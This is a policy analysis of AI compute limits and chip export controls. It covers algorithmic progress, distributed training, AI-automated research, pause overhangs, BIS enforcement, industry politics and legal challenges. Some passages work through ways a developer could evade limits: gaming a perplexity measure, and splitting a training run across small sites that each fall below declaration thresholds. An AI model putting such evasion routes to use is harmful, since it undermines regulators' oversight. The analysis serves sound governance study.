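### Do better methods need large experiments?

A compute limit would also slow research, because some methods are useful only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training older and newer designs with different amounts of compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold gain.

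This suggests that some of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at larger and larger scales, which a compute limit would stop. The evidence is thin, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the results for large models are extrapolations. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which might continue under a limit.

Researchers also need large runs to find out which ideas work at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". But a developer confined to 10²⁴ FLOP can still find methods that erode the limit, because it needs only methods that work at that scale and can test them at full size.

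A limit on the size of each run does little to limit the total amount of research, because a company can do many smaller runs. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could together complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP every 24 minutes. The treaty draft would partly address this by requiring approval for runs above 10²² FLOP.

Progress under a limit would probably be slower than Ho's figure of 10 times a year, but a regulator could not count on it to be steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare design changes. A 352-fold gain equals more than five years of threefold annual progress, so one discovery could make a schedule that cut the limit by two-thirds every year inadequate.

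### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, through reinforcement learning or by letting it reason longer before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

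Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which combine reinforcement learning with extra inference. Ho cites another estimate that early reasoning models had an advantage on science and mathematics tests equivalent to roughly 10 times their training compute. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match an older kind of model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

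A limit on total training FLOP would restrict reinforcement learning, if the law counted it, but would not restrict inference. By Epoch AI's measure, hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If better methods multiply that by the threefold gain in *The Price of Progress*, the world can run about 14 times as much AI work of a given quality each year as the year before. Limits on cluster size would do little to stop people from running models, because the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

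#### Limiting loss instead of FLOP

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Developers could not get around a perplexity limit by using a more efficient pretraining method, as they could with a FLOP limit.

Post-training would still weaken a limit on pretraining loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort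 into everything else. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) also notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

A developer could also cheat on the measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, the worst possible score, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but would need to read training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit as one part of a broader system.

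### Training across distant sites

Limits on cluster size depend on the assumption that a large training run needs many chips in one place. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates to the model's weights after every step. For a model with 50 billion weights stored in two bytes each, an update is 100 gigabytes, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. If the computation for each step takes less than a minute, chips at distant sites would spend nearly all their time waiting for updates.

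Researchers have reduced this problem by exchanging updates less often. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model and combines it with the others only occasionally. In their tests with eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The following year the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens across three continents. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took

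6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

This is about one-seventeenth of the treaty draft's upper limit. Finishing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take about 290 H100s, or 20 sites with 15 chips each, if communication caused no delays. Each site would be just below the size that owners must declare under the draft, and would draw only about 20 kilowatts. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, so the run would be illegal, but inspectors would have to find the connection between sites that each looked lawful.

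Limited memory makes large models harder to train this way. In the simplest version of DiLoCo, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. Fifteen H100s have 1,200 gigabytes of memory, and training commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, so they can train a model of about 75 billion weights. Developers can split a larger model between sites, but the sites then have to exchange data constantly.

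Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because most sites only need to receive the current weights and send back the model's attempts. Better methods also reduce the number of sites needed. After one year of tenfold progress, a run that now takes 290 chips would need only 29, which a developer could fit into two sites.

### AI systems doing AI research

AI systems can speed up the research that weakens a limit. In the formula, if research moves *s* times as fast, *t* becomes *s × t*. Doubling the speed of research would turn threefold annual progress into ninefold, and the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip in about 15 months instead of 30. This is an upper estimate of the effect of any given increase in researchers' output, because researchers also need chips for experiments.

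METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. It found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks, and that public models have reached up to 27 hours (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The effect on research speed is less certain. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

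Companies' internal data show AI succeeding at shorter tasks than the test results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's tests with AI's performance on real work at two companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

Another objection is to METR's view that AI use caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its agents were too weak to be the cause, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, AI-driven research has weakened compute limits less than METR's explanation implies, though the agents doing that research have since become much more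 capable.

The greatest danger to a limit is a feedback loop in which AI systems find better methods, and those methods produce AI systems that are better at research. In the standard model, progress accelerates if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency. Existing estimates fall both above and below that threshold. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but sees a roughly 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year if AI research were automated. After such a gain, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could do what takes 10²⁹ FLOP today.

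A limit on training runs would not stop AI agents from doing research, because they run on inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In its illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and moves most of the freed compute to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, by a year. They consider a year too short to prevent disaster by itself, and would use it to set up stronger rules.

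### Would a pause end in a jump?

Critics of a pause argue that it would create an overhang, a build-up of chips and ideas that developers would use all at once when the pause ended. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position, but is more open to controlling the speed of development.

The size of the build-up depends on what continues during the pause:

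build-up = growth in chips × improvement in methods

If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5 times a year, a complete two-year halt to training would leave developers with the following multiples of today's effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods:

| What continues during the pause | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 56× | 625× |
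| Research only | 9× | 100× |
| Chip production only | 6× | 6× |
| Neither | 1× | 1× |

The top row assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate and find new methods just as quickly even if they stopped training large models. Demand for inference might keep chip sales high, but research would probably slow. The calculation also treats all chips as available for training, although many would be serving customers.

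Even the full jump would only bring AI back to about where it would have been without the pause. The case against pausing therefore has to depend on the harm done by faster change afterwards, such as governments having less time to react to each new model, or on who gains from it, such as rivals who steal or copy the stored methods. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if this later damage outweighs the benefit of the extra time. That benefit depends on how people use the time. A two-year pause could justify a large jump if it produced successful safety research, but might not if people only waited.

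OpenAI may have gone through a small version of this. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a backlog of chips. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described its model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and METR dates the sudden acceleration in loss to February. gw offers this as the default explanation, not an established fact. If it is right, a company can use up a backlog within months. But OpenAI was free to do research and buy chips throughout, so its experience is weak evidence about a pause that restricted both.

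The kind of limit also matters. Under a FLOP limit, developers can use better methods as soon as they find them, so the limit becomes less effective over time, but fewer unused methods accumulate. Under a loss limit, better pretraining methods stay unused until the limit is loosened. Under a cap on research compute, a company may still have chips that it could quickly switch back to research.

Freezing chip production would reduce the 56-fold jump to ninefold, and restricting research as the treaty draft proposes would reduce it further. A production freeze would be easier to verify than a research ban, but it would leave fewer chips for everyone who uses existing AI. Governments could also raise the limit in steps. If only chips had accumulated, a FLOP limit that doubled every three months would take about eight months to allow use of the full sixfold backlog.

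## Who would enforce these rules, and who resists them?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would enforce most of the chip rules. In July 2026 it had 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials abroad. Its enforcement staff also handle cases involving guns, aircraft parts and other goods. No American agency yet has the power to enforce a limit on training AI models. Chipmakers are the main opponents of tighter export controls, while the White House and Republican leaders in Congress are the main opponents of limits on AI development.

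### The size of BIS

BIS has asked Congress to more than double its enforcement staff for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The enforcement figures below come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by the bureau's head, Kessler (2026), and the agency totals come from Torres Trade Law.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
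| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler told a House committee that the enforcement unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger". The request falls far short of even one order of magnitude, which would mean ten times the staff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but Congress gave it less. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, or 10.5% of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

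The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In these checks, an official confirms that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. Export control officers based at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. A House bill reproduced on congress.wiki says there were only 11 such officers in 2025. If so, each did an average of nearly 150 checks that year, often in several countries.

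Auditors found that BIS did not always complete the checks it selected. In fiscal 2024, it chose 174 of the 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). A low rate can be reasonable, because most exports are harmless and BIS picks the risky ones. But of the 642 checks it chose over five years, 99 were still open in its records, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the bureau's case system does not send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

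#### Penalties

BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. A few large cases account for much of the money. Cadence, which makes chip design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment.

Neither case involved the sale of AI chips. The largest AI chip case, over Supermicro's servers, had only reached the indictment stage when BIS described it to Congress. In February 2026, lawmakers were still waiting to learn what penalty TSMC would face over chips that reached Huawei, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*. The record therefore shows that BIS can punish large American suppliers, but provides less evidence about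 whether it can stop chip smugglers.

The maximum administrative fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the deal, and the bureau's enforcement chief has told Congress that this is too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that investigators detect about a quarter of chip smuggling. If every detected sale led to a fine of twice its value, a smuggler would expect to lose

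0.25 × 2 = 0.5

of the value of each sale. A smuggler whose profit was more than half the sale price could still come out ahead. Prison sentences of up to 20 years add to the deterrent, but only for people whom American authorities can arrest.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that more agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025, and its cases brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties. These figures support his financial argument, but they don't show how many chips were kept out of China.

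### What new rules would add to the work

Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100-equivalents. In the first half of the year, 22% of new compute went outside the United States. If the same share of Nvidia's output went abroad, that would be about 5 million H100-equivalents, or around 2 million Blackwell chips in 250,000 eight-chip servers. Even if each of BIS's 1,840 checks had covered a different AI server, BIS would have checked less than 1% of them.

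Inspectors can sample chips at each site, so their workload depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. If BIS visited 1,000 foreign sites twice a year, it would make 2,000 visits, more than all the checks it made in fiscal 2025 for every kind of product.

Licensing takes staff too. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. In 2024 the average was 60 days, and the House bill puts the number of applications at more than 45,000. So BIS seems to have handled about a third fewer applications in 2025 without getting faster, although a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. The November 2026 rule adds applications from five more countries and from data centers with large Chinese customers.

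Under the Chip Security Act, the bureau would receive reports of failed location checks. In the earlier example of a million exported chips, the system flags 78,500, or about 260 for each of the bureau's current enforcement positions. Many of those chips would be in the same buildings, so one visit could resolve hundreds of reports.

Enforcing an international halt would take more people. Shavit's scheme would need nearly 390 inspectors for the chip stock expected at the end of 2026, more than 15 times the number of officials the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has abroad.

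A national limit on the largest training runs would be easier to staff, because few companies can afford such runs. If a regulator put ten inspectors in each of 15 companies, it would need 150 people, about half the bureau's enforcement staff. The inspectors would have to understand AI training well enough to question the people doing it, and the government would compete with AI companies to hire them.

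### What companies and campaigners want

Nvidia has the most to lose, because it sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026 but was back in charge by the end of the month. He left in a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of sending chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response.

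In his 3 December written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. These principles allow large sales abroad, including to China, as long as American buyers come first.

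Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers are taking Nvidia's chips into China, but said that no company could stop them alone. Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. This defence is limited because the export rules also cover sellers who deliberately avoid learning the facts.

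In June 2026 Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer proposed a bill that would make American cloud providers find out whether certain foreign entities are using their data centers to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The largest providers have not been open about their Chinese customers.

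People with national security backgrounds tend to support the controls as a way to stay ahead of China. David Feith, a former technology director at the National Security Council, made that case to the Senate Banking Committee in June (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). AI safety and policy groups often support the same measures for other reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter urging Congress to grant the bureau's full proposed budget increase of $215 million.

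Some politicians want both stronger chip controls and limits on AI itself. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" (Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, spoke only about security, saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (quoted by Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The two senators can therefore vote for the same export bill but disagree about whether American companies should slow down.

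The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have asked for more government oversight, which puts them at odds with President Trump, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their companies have commercial as well as safety reasons for asking. If a limit applied to every developer, none of them would have to slow down alone, and smaller rivals might find strict licensing harder to afford. A chipmaker gets neither benefit from a limit that reduces demand for chips.

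### A divided administration

The Trump administration wants to sell American AI abroad and to keep it from rivals. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for exporting the "full AI technology stack" to allies while strengthening enforcement against diversion, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). These aims are compatible when the buyer is a close ally with good controls, but they conflict when a country such as Malaysia wants many chips and BIS thinks some will end up in China.

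Officials also disagree about selling Nvidia's chips overseas, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). One sign is that BIS attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. At about the same time, Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of his job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

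These divisions matter because BIS can change policy without changing the law. Its annual report lists the 2025 restriction on the H20 chip as an achievement, although officials said a few months after imposing it that they would license sales. The report also says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, a list of buyers under special restrictions, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The Biden period was longer, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

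Sellers and even members of Congress can lose track of which rules apply. In August 2026 Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to make clear that its rule on checking chip designers' orders was still in effect, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026).

### Allies and host countries

The US Bureau of Industry and Security depends on Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan to control what their companies supply, and on the countries that host data centers to monitor them. In its annual report, the bureau says that allies' controls do not fully match American ones and that chipmaking equipment is a particular concern.

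The US government has tried to close the gap with trade deals that require partners to align their controls and cooperate on enforcement. It has also put pressure on companies directly. Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China used to receive American equipment without individual licences. BIS ended that arrangement and now controls the factories' capacity and level of technology, which gives it leverage over the South Korean companies that make the memory AI chips need. South Korea has reason to resent this control because its companies have invested heavily in those factories.

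Allied suppliers that match American rules give up sales to China. They may agree to this if they share the security concern or fear losing access to American technology. They have less reason to agree if the US government licenses its own companies to sell better chips to the same customers, as it did with the H200.

Countries that host data centers want investment and chips, and lose both if they refuse to cooperate. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025, and Singapore has prosecuted people accused of lying about where servers were going. But neither country gains much from searching its data centers for Chinese customers, because those customers pay rent too.

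The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have signed agreements to invest in American chips under security conditions that BIS describes as strong. The November rule still requires licences for both countries, so Washington can withhold future shipments if they break the agreements. That threat weakens as the two countries stockpile chips, and it would weaken further if Huawei could offer a good alternative.

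### Chinese retaliation

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets inside many motors and machines. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which goes into some kinds of chips. The Chinese government has used this position to respond to American controls.

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. In late September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Ten days later, China announced licence requirements for foreign-made products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The rule worked much like the American rules covering chips made in Taiwan, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips.

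After Trump and Xi met that October, each government suspended its new rule for a year. So retaliation had led Washington to suspend an export control, which smuggling had never done. Western countries can mine and refine more of these minerals, but new plants take years to build.

American officials were preparing for a Chinese response when BIS issued the November 2026 rule, according to Hindustan Times. The two governments still held their Shenzhen summit three days later. Beijing can also hurt American companies without restricting minerals. For example, it has opened a competition case against Nvidia and told Chinese firms not to buy from the company.

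The threat of retaliation matters most for policies meant to slow a rival. China would have no reason to retaliate against a limit that applied only to American companies, and a treaty would bind China and the United States to the same limits.

### Early effects and the cost of compliance

The November rule seems to have changed companies' behaviour within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a South Korean news report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers the customers have already ordered. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused related loans.

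These are industry reports, some second-hand, and no official figures confirm them yet. Nanos and colleagues estimate from trade statistics that $11 billion or more in trade is at stake in 2026. If the reports are right, companies are going further than the rule, which requires licences for shipments to these countries but does not ban them. Honest Malaysian buyers would then lose access to chips along with smugglers.

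Delay is expensive even when BIS approves a sale. Suppose a company in Thailand orders 5,000 H100s for $150 million and waits 62 days for the licence. At $2 per chip per hour, it loses

5,000 × $2 × 24 × 62 ≈ $15 million

in rent, a tenth of the purchase price. Operators with several sites may also need to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, as Morrison Foerster point out.

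Government training and outreach for companies have slowed as penalties rise, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). BIS did answer 35,516 phone calls and emails from exporters in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before. Large companies can hire lawyers to make up for the lost help, but small ones may stop selling to difficult markets.

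### Why bills pass or stall

Export control bills often fail to become law despite support from both parties. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House easily but then stalled in the Senate, where the Banking Committee handles export controls. Its chairman can hold up a bill that most members support, and floor time is scarce.

Sponsors therefore try to attach their bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. A member who dislikes the Chip Security Act would have to vote against the whole military budget to stop it. Supporters get a law sooner this way, but a weaker one, because the leaders who negotiate the package can demand changes first. Committee members had already lengthened the Chip Security Act's deadlines, and negotiators softened the MATCH Act.

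Modest bills can pass on their own. Since August 2025, for example, a law has required BIS to report to Congress each year on certain licences and end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The law places no new duty on exporters, but a lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) expected it to slow licensing because BIS is "chronically understaffed".

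Bills to limit AI development are harder to enact. Fortune reported in September that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Public concern is growing, particularly about AI's effect on the environment, and possible 2028 presidential candidates have been publishing AI plans. The issue also crosses party lines, and in September Sanders attended an AI conference with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. But voters who dislike data centers may not want a ban on superintelligence, so general concern does not guarantee support for any particular bill.

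### Challenges in court

Companies would find it hard to overturn an export rule in court. The 2018 export control act exempts BIS from most of the law on how agencies make rules, including the usual right to sue over a rule. A company could still argue that a rule violates the Constitution or goes beyond the act. The weakest part of the November rule may be its claims about earlier rental contracts, since an operator punished over such a contract could argue that it had no fair warning.

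Sometimes nobody with a good case wants to sue. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the deal's legality was in doubt. Nvidia was best placed to challenge it, but wanted the export licences.

Laws that restrict AI development would face different constitutional challenges. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A ban on publishing model weights or research would therefore be harder to defend than a limit on how many chips a company may use for training. Owners forced to destroy a model might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

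### Could such a regime work?

Critics can argue that governments will never enforce these rules well enough. BIS has 25 enforcement officials abroad to watch a trade in millions of chips, and a smuggler needs only one careless seller or friendly official. The countries that host the chips profit from them. China can threaten the supply of minerals until the US government backs down, and a president can reverse the policy after a phone call from a chief executive. Honest companies would bear the costs while determined buyers still got chips. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so enforcement gets harder each year.

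Supporters can answer that BIS doesn't have to watch every chip, because it can make a few large companies do much of the monitoring. Nvidia, Dell and the banks appear to have reacted to the November rule before BIS could have inspected any data center under it. They did so because they could lose far more from a breach than from a cancelled order. The staff shortage is also cheap to fix. The extra $179 million BIS wants for enforcement would buy about 6,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or 0.03% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026.

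The reply is persuasive for export controls, which can keep a rival behind even if some chips get through. It is less persuasive for a worldwide halt, where one missed cluster could matter and a government might be hiding it. Companies obey BIS largely because they want to keep buying and selling chips. A halt that stopped chip production would remove that incentive, so governments would have to rely much more on their own inspectors.
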